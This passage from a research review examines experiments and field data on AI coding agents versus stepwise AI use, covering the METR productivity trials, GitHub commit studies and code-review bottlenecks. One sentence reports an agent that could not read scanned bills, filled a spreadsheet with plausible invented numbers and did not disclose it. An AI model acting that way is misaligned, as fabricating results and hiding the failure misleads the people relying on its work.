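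This is nearly the reverse of the OpenHands result, where the agent produced more correct solutions but saved no time. Both results could be right. OpenHands ran in a separate web application and its users found it slow, whereas Copilot's two modes share an editor. The tasks may also explain the difference. If developers could finish most of the onboarding work with either mode, the agent had few failures to prevent and could only make them faster. With 24 participants, the lack of a significant difference in correctness is weak evidence that there was none.

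The interaction data also showed developers moving from active collaboration to passive supervision, and Appelt and Glauben worry that this leads to over-reliance and loss of skill. This shift also makes the workload figure hard to interpret, because workload falls both when an agent takes over tedious work and does it well and when the developer stops checking the agent's work.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood the code they produced with AI. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a five-by-five variant of tic-tac-toe with one of two AI tools, assigned at random. Both tools used GPT-4.1 and the same editor. One was an agent that edited the students' files, and the other was a chatbot that could not see their code and supplied at most five lines of generic code at a time. The students with the agent finished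 sooner and met more of the requirements.

They then answered questions about their own code without looking at it. When shown two snippets that did the same thing, students in the agent group correctly picked the one from their program 59 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the chatbot group. Guessing would give 50 percent. The agent group was also worse at saying what a piece of code was for (63 percent against 86), but about equally good at predicting what would happen if someone changed it (74 against 75).

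Afterwards everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their game, using only the restricted chatbot. The agent group started from more complete programs but did not do significantly better. According to the researchers' analysis, the better starting point raised the group's performance on the new task by about 18 percentage points, but weaker understanding lowered it by about 20. If the experiment had stopped after the first task, it would have shown only the benefit of using the agent.

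The chatbot was far more limited than any assistant that programmers would choose, so this was closer to a comparison between using an agent and writing the code by hand. Nearly 80 percent of the agent group's prompts were copied from the requirements, but the students accepted the agent's changes in different ways. Those who accepted changes file by file scored 78 percent on the comprehension questions, and those who let changes through by sending another prompt scored 62 percent. Each of these categories had only six or seven students, and those who accepted changes file by file already knew more about web programming. Even so, they scored below the chatbot group's average.

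### Evidence from other kinds of work

Outside programming, the study that comes closest to comparing delegation with step-by-step use is *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* by Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025). They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. The freelancers could use any tools they liked. Compared with those who used no AI, freelancers who used it for particular steps worked 24.3 percent faster, and those who relied on it for the entire task worked 17.7 percent slower, largely because they spent so long checking and debugging its output.

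This comparison rests on very few people. AI was involved in 24.5 percent of the freelancers' workflows, and three quarters of those used it for parts of the task. That makes about nine people who used AI stepwise and three who delegated the whole task. They chose their own way of working, and they were not all doing the same tasks. Wang and colleagues also say that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over the whole task, and such people might have been slow even without AI. The 17.7 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much delegation slows people down.

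The recordings are better evidence of how the work changed. The researchers matched up the steps that different people took on the same task. Two people working without AI shared 84 percent of their steps on average. Those who used AI for parts of the task followed 77 percent of the usual steps. They might, for example, ask ChatGPT for logo ideas instead of browsing templates. When people handed over the whole task, that share fell to 40 percent, and their work shifted from building to reviewing and debugging.

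They had good reason to review, because when the researchers also gave the 16 tasks to agents working alone, one that could not read some scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers and did not mention it. In a demonstration with a single case, an agent had failed a data analysis task because it could not find the files. A person did only that step, and the agent then completed the analysis correctly, 68.7 percent faster than a human working alone.

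*Human Tool* (2026) tests a more deliberate version of this arrangement, in which the agent runs the work and asks the person for preferences, choices and knowledge. People working this way produced better results on a planning task and a creative task, and reported less mental effort on the creative one. Interviews suggested that they benefited because the agent divided up the work and kept track of it. The user still makes the important decisions along the way, so the gain is weak evidence about what happens when an agent works alone.

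Telling people how to work with AI can also make them perform worse. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment in which pairs wrote documents with Copilot. Pairs who followed a prescribed procedure were half as likely as other pairs to reach a set standard of quality within 30 minutes. The time of day may account for some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason for caution about experiments that assign people to an unfamiliar way of working, because their results also reflect the time and effort spent learning it.

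### Tool and mode change together

In none of the four main comparisons so far was the way of working the only thing that differed.

| Study | Same on both sides | Different, besides the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Person, type of task, time limit | Product, model, interface, ability to run code, user's experience with the tool |
| Appelt and Glauben | Product, editor | Ability to edit files and run commands |
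| Balepur and colleagues | Model, editor, task | Access to the user's files, amount of code the AI could supply |
| Wang and colleagues | Pool of tasks | Worker, expertise, choice of AI tool |

In the OpenHands experiment, the choice of model probably mattered least of the differences between the two tools. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and students could select the same model or one of several competing models in Copilot's chat. The students all used Copilot regularly, which gave it an advantage, but OpenHands had the advantage of being able to run code, which could explain much of the result.

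In the task about house sales, someone has to write a program that fetches the data, run it, find out that the website has blocked the request or that half the prices are missing, and change the program. An agent can repeat these steps many times by itself. A student with Copilot has to carry out every round by hand, and 40 minutes is not long for that. But the student could also have used OpenHands step by step, asking it to fetch a single sale, looking at the result, asking for the other 49, and checking those before going on to the analysis. The agent would still have run its own code, and she would have made the intermediate decisions. Nobody was assigned to work like that, so the experiment can't show whether students succeeded because they supervised less or because they had a more capable tool.

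The Copilot sessions were not purely stepwise either, since students usually began by pasting in the whole task. Copilot's chat panel also had an agent mode at the time. The paper reports that students always ran the code themselves when they worked with Copilot, which suggests that they made little use of the agent mode.

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two. This is the study mentioned earlier of 19 developers using Cursor, in which some handed over the whole task and others split it up. The developers, all at Microsoft, worked on 33 open issues (bugs or requested features) in projects they already knew. They all used the same agent and the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They solved 38 percent of the issues they handed over whole and 83 percent of those they worked through in steps. Working in steps took more prompts, an average of 11 per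 issue compared with 7.

The developers chose their own approach, so the gap could reflect differences in the issues or the people. One developer reported trusting the agent with self-contained issues but guiding it through those that touched many parts of the code. If others did the same, the stepwise issues were harder, and the advantage of working in steps was larger than the measured gap. But the developers who worked in steps also read more of the existing code and told the agent more about how the project worked, which might have helped them with either approach. There were only 16 successes in total. Kumar and colleagues ran no statistical tests and warn against generalising.

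On whether to delegate or work step by step, I would still give this study more weight than the larger differences between products, because here the tool stays the same. It also fits the OpenHands result. Both findings make sense if agents help mainly because they can act, and if people using the models of early 2025 did better when they stayed involved. To confirm that, researchers would have to randomly assign the two ways of working with a single agent.

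### Forty minutes with an agent is not long delegation

Even the developers who handed over a whole issue mostly watched the agent work. Across the study, developers followed the agent's work in real time after 84 percent of their prompts. The students using OpenHands had no other tasks to do. Both groups supervised interactive agents, which falls somewhere between stepwise and delegated use.

A short session removes most of the time and effort that delegation usually takes. The researchers had already written the task description, so the students spent almost no time on the brief. They also found out within minutes if something had gone wrong. Nobody had to merge the code into a real project or maintain it afterwards.

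It also removes most of the benefit. In successful sessions, OpenHands ran for about 15 minutes in total. A student who sent four messages would have waited less than four minutes each time on average, which is hardly enough to start on anything else. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could use the time for other tasks or to launch more agents. By the fan-out formula, 12.5 minutes of attention and 15.4 minutes of running time would let one person keep about 2.2 agents busy if switching between them took no time or effort, but the experiment did not test this. Students with two agents would have had less time to notice the dark mode that would not switch off, and OpenHands had already failed on the data and bug tasks when it worked alone.

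## Trials that allow AI without fixing how it is used

Most of the experiments above assigned participants their tasks, and most gave them little time. METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, ran two trials in which experienced programmers did their own tasks on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use it however they liked, or not at all. These trials therefore estimate the effect of having AI available, with each person choosing their own mix of stepwise use and delegation.

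### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, including the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

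Each developer listed tasks such as fixing bugs and adding features, preferably of no more than two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the tasks, allowing AI for 136 and forbidding it, including AI autocomplete, for 110. Afterwards the developers reported how long they had actively worked on each task, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review but not time spent waiting for the review.

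To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where *T* is the reported time, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast for the task without AI, and ε is random variation. The change in task time is then exp(β) − 1. It came to plus 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from plus 2 to plus 39. The forecasts are in the equation because some tasks are much bigger than others, and the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly bigger on average. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34 percent.

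The trial had so few developers that the true slowdown could have been close to zero. The measured slowdown doesn't seem to come from how the developers reported their time, because on tasks with usable screen recordings it was 25 percent by the length of the recordings and 24 percent by the developers' own figures.

### Agents on a short lead

The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time. They used Cursor's agent features in 55 percent of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat in 48 percent, so some tasks involved both. The developers didn't prompt a model in about 16 percent of the AI-allowed tasks that the researchers examined on video.

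Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all said they had to modify it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes. One developer lost at least an hour this way before writing the code himself.

The researchers also labelled what the developers were doing in the recordings, to within about ten seconds. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for the model. Prompting and, more surprisingly, extra idle time made up the rest of the difference. These shares come from only 44 AI-allowed tasks, and short tasks are over-represented because the researchers labelled the shortest recordings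 first.

Four percent of a two-hour task is about five minutes, too little time for an agent to work unattended for long. One developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds, while another reported waits of a couple of minutes for larger changes. The 19 percent is therefore an estimate for closely supervised AI, much of it used step by step, even though the tools included an agent.

Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, described this supervision in an essay. He maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and he did 19 tasks over several weekends in March and April 2025. He was allowed to use AI on nine of them, and he mostly used Cursor's agent mode. When he asked the agent to write tests for known bugs, it didn't follow the conventions in neighbouring files, and it made up new things to test instead of reproducing the reported bug. He refined his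 prompt until the agent could produce three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong again and he had to restart the session.

Denicola had expected this job to take an hour, and it took four hours and 20 minutes. Another task that allowed AI took just over four hours instead of the 30 minutes he expected. He warns against drawing conclusions from such cases, because he both overestimated and underestimated how long tasks would take, with and without AI. A single developer's overruns can't show how AI affected his speed, which is why the trial needed many tasks and random assignment.

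Denicola also says that METR did not set up the trial to measure several agents working in parallel. Becker and colleagues report that developers sometimes had more than one task open, but he remembers working on one at a time. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, both designed for delegation, had not yet come out. Claude Code existed only as a preview, and he gave up on it because it could not reach his test server.

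He wrote that if he were doing the same work after the trial, he would describe all nine tasks in detail and give each to its own agent. An agent that got stuck for half an hour would then matter little, because he would be reviewing the others. This was a plan rather than a result, and by the fan-out formula, all nine agents would stay busy only if each ran for about eight times as long as he spent briefing and checking it.

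### How much faster the developers thought they were

The developers expected AI to reduce their task times by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had reduced them by 20 percent. Experts who forecast the result were even less accurate. The table applies each percentage to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' average forecast | 61 |
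| Machine-learning experts' average forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on tasks where they predicted it would cut the time by a third or more. But they misjudged how long their AI-allowed tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe for a single task.

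This mistake helps explain how an optional tool could slow anyone down. In McKenzie's interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker stresses that developers were allowed but never required to use AI. If they had cared only about speed and known which tasks AI would slow down, they would not have used it on those tasks, and the average completion time could not have risen.

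The developers may also have cared about things other than speed. Some found that working with AI took less effort, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial. Denicola enjoyed treating repetitive tasks as a game in which he tried to get the agent to do everything, though he doubted that it was faster. A developer can reasonably accept a longer task if it is less tedious, but this doesn't explain why most of them thought their tasks had taken less time.

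Quentin Anthony, another participant, offers two explanations in Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR findings*. First, people remember that solving a bug with a model was more fun than working through it alone, but forget how long it took. Second, after 30 minutes of failed prompting, they are reluctant to abandon the attempt and start again by hand. He advises developers to set a time limit, such as ten minutes, after which they write the function themselves.

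Anthony was one of four participants whom AI sped up. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that his tasks took 38 percent less time when AI was allowed. But he did only ten tasks, five with AI allowed and five without, so the figure is very uncertain. He attributes the difference between developers mainly to whether their tasks suited the models.

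More practice with the tools might also have helped, though the evidence for this is weak. In the paper, only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and he had a speedup of about 25 percent. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had understated his experience and had also passed 50 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks brings the estimated speedup for this group to about zero.

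### Why the first trial still matters

Becker and colleagues' trial is the only evidence so far in this report that combines real work, random assignment and a measure of time that AI cannot easily distort. Earlier laboratory experiments found large speedups on artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues' figure of 56 percent, for example, came from programmers who wrote a basic web server. Other researchers studied real work but counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which AI can inflate. Becker and colleagues had developers define their tasks before the random assignment, and the code had to meet the standards of established projects.

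The trial also used up-to-date tools. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke, a frequent critic of AI studies, praises this one for using the best models and tools then available, when many others relied on much older ones.

The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured may last longer than the 19 percent slowdown. If a company had asked these 16 people whether AI was helping, they would have said that tasks were taking a fifth less time when they were taking about a fifth more. Better models can turn the slowdown into a speedup, but they don't show developers how long a task would have taken without AI. Becker calls self-reports unreliable, but does not claim from one small trial that they are always too optimistic.

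The slowdown depends on the setting. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and they said the models lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. One gave the example of a line of code that had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case. Becker and colleagues say the results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

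### The late-2025 repeat

In August 2025 METR started a second trial, which it described the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

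| Group | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The intervals for both late-2025 estimates include zero. But for the returning developers, chance would not easily produce a change as large as the one since the first trial, which is roughly 2.3 times its standard error, calculated from the intervals as if the two trials were independent. That would be fair evidence of an improvement if the trials had been alike in other respects, but they were not.

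From conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It also says that its central estimate is probably a bad proxy for the real effect on these developers. The main reason is that agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread during 2025, and the people who used them no longer worked in a way the trial could measure.

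#### Missing developers and missing tasks

Some developers would no longer take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. After the first trial, one participant had already said he was unlikely to join another for that reason. By late 2025, enough developers were refusing that the trial systematically missed those with the highest expectations of AI.

Of the developers who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

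Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change the measured effect of AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All eleven would take 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, a reduction of 45 percent. The first trial's method, which gives every task equal weight, would show a reduction of 19 percent. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, both calculations show no reduction.

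Both biases probably make the trial understate the speedup, because the missing developers and tasks are those for which people expected the most from AI. METR regards its estimates as likely lower bounds, but they don't show how much larger the true effect is. METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. The first trial also showed how wrong people's expectations of AI can be. Separately, if the developer would never have done the 20-hour task by hand, AI enabled him to do something new rather than saving him 18 hours.

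METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the cut contributed to the refusals and withheld tasks, though less than the developers' higher expectations of AI did. To that extent, the cut pushes the estimate in the same direction. But developers willing to take part for $50 may differ in other ways from those willing to for $150, and nobody knows how that affects a comparison of the two trials.

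#### When time per task loses its meaning

Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. In the earlier worked example, a developer who delegated would show a 59 percent reduction if she reported her attention time and a 9 percent reduction if she reported the elapsed time. Both answers are honest, but an average across developers who answer differently measures neither attention time nor elapsed time.

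The direction of this error is unknown. Developers who count all of the agent's running time make AI look less useful than it is to someone with other work to do. Those who count only their own minutes may leave out the time they lose by switching between tasks. If the interruptions slow down another task, the lost time is counted toward that task, and if it is one of the trial's no-AI tasks, AI looks better than it is. METR's instruction in the first trial to count only active time was clear enough when developers spent a few minutes in total waiting for the model.

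Several other problems could also bias the estimate either way:

- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. If they dropped the tasks that turned out to be hardest, the remaining no-AI tasks look quick and AI looks worse. If they dropped easy but tedious ones, the opposite happens. In the first trial, developers had left similar numbers unfinished, seven without AI and six with it.
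- Some produced work of different quality with AI, or wrote different amounts of documentation and tests. The trial then compares the times for two different products.
- Some chose different kinds of task because they had agents, and these tasks played to the strengths of AI. An hour saved on such a task may be worth more or less than an hour saved on the work it replaced.

METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks, but for comparing delegated and stepwise use, the ambiguity about time is at least as serious. The missing developers and tasks were probably among those best suited to delegation, and among the developers who stayed, the times of those who delegated are the hardest to interpret. As delegation spreads, we therefore learn less about it from trials that let people use AI as they like, even if those trials recruit more people. METR has since been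 changing its trial design.

### Misreadings in both directions

Becker and colleagues expected people to misread the first result. Their paper lists claims it does not support, such as that AI fails to speed up most developers or that future systems would not speed up the developers in the trial. METR (2025) also described how it had tried to prevent predictable misinterpretations without distorting the findings. Becker told McKenzie he had been pleasantly surprised by how well people understood the caveats.

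The caveat about dates became easier to overlook as time passed. Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19 percent", 2026) reported the result as news on 24 July 2026, more than a year after the developers had done the tasks and five months after METR had published the repeat. The title also changes the measure slightly, because taking 19 percent longer per task means completing about 16 percent fewer tasks per hour.

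Birchtree's blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) describes the trial as being about "coding agents". This is partly right, but the developers supervised their agents closely. Anyone who cites the 19 percent slowdown as evidence against the agents of late 2026, which can run for hours while the user does something else, is applying it to different models used in a different way.

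Other people took the second trial as proof of a gain. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) responded in April to posts claiming that new METR research had found an 18 percent productivity boost. The 18 percent comes from ten returning developers, its interval includes a small slowdown, and METR itself said the data were unreliable. The figure is also a reduction in time, which would mean about 22 percent more tasks per hour if it were reliable.

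*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review published in August, makes the opposite mistake. It states that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", but the estimate went from tasks taking 19 percent longer to tasks taking 18 percent less time. The error may come from the wording of METR's post, which gives "a speedup of -18%". The minus sign means that tasks took less time, but a reader could easily take a negative speedup for a slowdown. Denicola's essay instead uses negative numbers for slower work, and gives the interval for the first trial as −40 to −2 percent.

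## Records of developers and firms after agents arrive

METR's second trial lost developers who refused to work without AI. Researchers who study records of ordinary work avoid this problem because they don't ask anyone to give up a tool. They find out when a developer or firm started using the tool and look at how output changed. Their samples are far larger, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so they have to estimate what the same developers or firms would have produced without them.

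The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a company starts using agents in June, and its programmers go from 100 commits a week to 150. Meanwhile, a similar company without agents goes from 100 to 120. Researchers credit the agents only with the difference, 30 commits a week. This is correct if the first company's weekly commits would also have risen by 20 without agents, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check whether commits at the two companies followed the same trend before June, but not whether they would have continued to do so without agents. If the first company bought agents because it was about to start a big project, researchers will count the project's commits as an effect of the agents.

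### What 180 percent more commits means

Demirer, Musolff and Yang used a version of this method on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They dated each person's adoption of a tool from traces in public code and from Microsoft's records of Copilot subscriptions and use. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving a public trace, so an apparent non-adopter from the same year might have been using it.

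Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment heavily in the first weeks. Commits rose by 36 percent with autocomplete, 109 percent with interactive agents and 34 percent with autonomous agents, each relative to the developer's own average before adoption. They add these increases up and round the running totals to 40, 140 and 180 percent.

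The 180 percent increase is the total for all three kinds of tool, not the effect of delegating work to an autonomous agent alone. People who take up autonomous agents keep the earlier tools, so the relevant increase is from 2.4 to 2.8 times the baseline, which is about 17 percent more commits, or about 14 percent with the unrounded estimates.

The paper's other headline figure, a 30 percent rise in releases, combines 10 percent for autocomplete with 20 percent for interactive agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no release effect for autonomous agents because these cannot release software directly. The 180 percent figure includes all three kinds of tool, so comparing it directly with the 30 percent figure is misleading.

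Even the 14 to 17 percent does not isolate what delegation adds, because developers who adopted an autonomous agent also used interactive agents about five times as much as before. To separate the two, the researchers credited autonomous agents with the commits in pull requests that an agent had opened, and interactive agents with the rest of the increase. If a developer delegates a bug fix and spends the free hour writing code herself, her commits from that hour are credited to interactive agents. So are the commits from an hour-long task that she gives to Claude Code on her own machine. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between the two kinds of agent is increasingly blurred.

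The percentages are also averages of individual changes, which give an occasional contributor as much weight as a prolific one. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55 percent, but together they produce only 11 percent more. Interactive agents did raise commits most among the least active quarter of developers, by 217 percent, compared with 62 percent among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 20 commits a week. Autonomous agents raised commits by 105 percent and 7 percent in the same two groups. A company whose programmers already commit often should therefore expect a much smaller increase than the average percentage.

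Effects also varied among interactive agents, with commits rising by 199 percent for Claude Code, 94 percent for Codex and 43 percent for GitHub's own agent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the tools or their users account for the differences. Newer models also increased the effect. Among people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, although they had not changed tools.

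The main worry about the design is that people adopt tools when they are about to be busy. To see how much this matters, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to a paid GitHub Pro account had little or no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, came with a lasting rise of about 23 percent, some of which may be a real benefit of Docker. The 109 percent rise for interactive agents is far larger. The 36 percent rise for autocomplete is closer to Docker's, but field experiments with random assignment had found a similar effect of roughly 26 percent.

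### From lines of code to released software

The increases shrink as the measure moves from raw code towards finished software.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
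| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

Most developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption, and the release figures leave them out. The 20 percent figure also combines tools with very different results, from about 29 percent for Claude Code to almost nothing for Codex and GitHub's interactive agent.

The shrinkage may occur because agents write longer code to do the same job. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordy code can't inflate the number of commits, pull requests or releases, and that the shrinkage also appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. They also found that the average commit did not get shorter, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. These are good answers about the decline from commits to releases, but they don't make the 741 percent a measure of useful work.

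The researchers' explanation is that people still do much of the work at the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what belongs together. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is high, plenty of code can compensate for a shortage of reviewers. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which is close to zero, so without more human effort at the later stages, most of the extra code does little for the finished product.

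The model can be worked through with a calculator. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, so σ = 0.25 gives ρ = −3. The parameter θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more from the stage before, and its best-fitting value is about 0.75. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. With that input, the formula gives 54 percent more files. Applying it again at each later stage gives 30 percent more commits, 19 percent more pull requests, 13 percent more projects and 9 percent more releases. These are close to the measured increases.

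With the same two values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59 percent and the number of releases by about 9 percent. On this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster typing could. Releases rose 20 percent with interactive agents, which fits the model only if the agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

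Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and its parameters suggestive. They fitted two parameters to five results for autocomplete alone, and assumed that every stage works the same way. The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas a real team can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

Analysts disagree about how long the bottleneck will last. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and shipped software may narrow as AI takes over later stages. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology divides software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argues that better models alone will not be enough to automate deciding and delivering. This disagreement is especially relevant to delegation, because a user who hands over a whole task has mostly handed over the execution.

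App store data help show whether people used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent. The additional apps may be worse, or more apps may be competing for the same attention, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The data also leave out programs that companies write for their own use.

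### The review queue

Public code on GitHub includes many hobby projects, whose developers may have no colleagues to review their work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The paper's August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The data link code on GitHub with calendars, records of AI use, and tasks in Jira, a program where teams list their work as "issues". Buying a new tool requires legal checks, security approval and a pilot, which take some firms much longer than others for reasons that seem to have little to do with how fast the firms are growing. Chen and Stratton therefore compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

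| Change after the firm adopts | Coding assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three increases for agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the rise in commits was. The numbers of completed issues and completed "epics" (whole features or projects) did not rise significantly with either kind of tool. Noisy data could explain the lack of significance, but for agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in completed work of more than 12 percent.

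A count of issues would miss any growth that came from firms making each issue bigger in response to agents. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average prediction. Firms also did not seem to be producing the same output with far fewer people. The data rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9 percent, although for engineers alone they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent.

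Code review limited the gain from agents. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer and drew more comments, and that reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The French developer site Developpez.com, in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* ("AI coding agents produce more code"), puts the rise in review time at 49 percent and says that requests for revision almost doubled.

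In their model, AI changes both the amount of code and its quality, and either change can overload reviewers. Suppose a team submits 100 changes a week and a quarter of them need a second review, for a total of 125 reviews. With agents, the team submits 123 changes and half need a second review. The number of changes rises 23 percent, but the number of reviews rises 48 percent, to about 185. If reviewers have no more time than before, the queue grows until someone stops writing code to help clear it or people approve changes without reading them properly.

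#### The November revision

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November 2026, and its central result changed. The new sample has 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the study. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) gives the main estimates from the revision, whose data run to August 2026. After firms adopt agents, lines of code rise by 44 percent, pull requests by 35.7 percent and completed issues by 13.7 percent, though Chen and Stratton call the last result borderline. The effect of assistants on completed issues remains essentially zero.

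The new estimate for completed issues is higher than the maximum the August version allowed. Newer models, longer experience with agents and the change in the sample could each have contributed. The Developpez.com headline, that agents produce more code but no more software, overstated the August results and fits the November ones poorly. A fairer summary is that completed work grew about a third as much as lines of code.

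Review slowed down further in the revised data. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1 percent. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to start, and the active part of the review took 58.5 percent longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 22.7 percent less labour into coding and 43.4 percent more into reviewing. At those rates, a programmer who used to write code for ten hours a week and review it for five would now write for 7.7 hours and review for 7.2, so her total hours would barely change.

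Woodruff had written earlier the same week that most teams rubber-stamp AI code, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revision. Reviewers at these firms left 38.6 percent more comments per change, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. He concludes that the bottleneck is a sign that reviewers are catching faults before they reach customers. His reading is reasonable, though he notes that firms that pay to track their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports does not measure serious failures in running software.

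Hiring more reviewers may not help much, because people already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. About 79 percent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but humans still did most of the reviewing. Chen and Stratton simulate how the speed of review could affect software output by 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output in their model rises by 57.8 percent and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent.

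Review may be only part of the explanation. In an article about an early version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that companies were cautious and gave AI low-risk work, such as old bugs and maintenance, rather than the features customers were waiting for. It also suggested that developers might be using the time they saved for more tests or more thorough reviews. In either case, agents could be useful without increasing the number of new features.

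There is some evidence on whether the mix of tasks changed, but only for assistants. In an earlier analysis of about 17 million issues, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, the economists Chen and Stratton found that 54 percent of a worker's tasks were of a kind that AI could readily help with. That share rose by only one percentage point after firms adopted Copilot or Cursor. They warn that agents may have very different effects.

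### When a project already uses AI

The measured gain from agents also depends on what people used before. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month by hand, 130 with an AI editor and 135 with agents. Switching to agents raises its output by 35 percent if it was working by hand, but by about 4 percent if it already used the editor.

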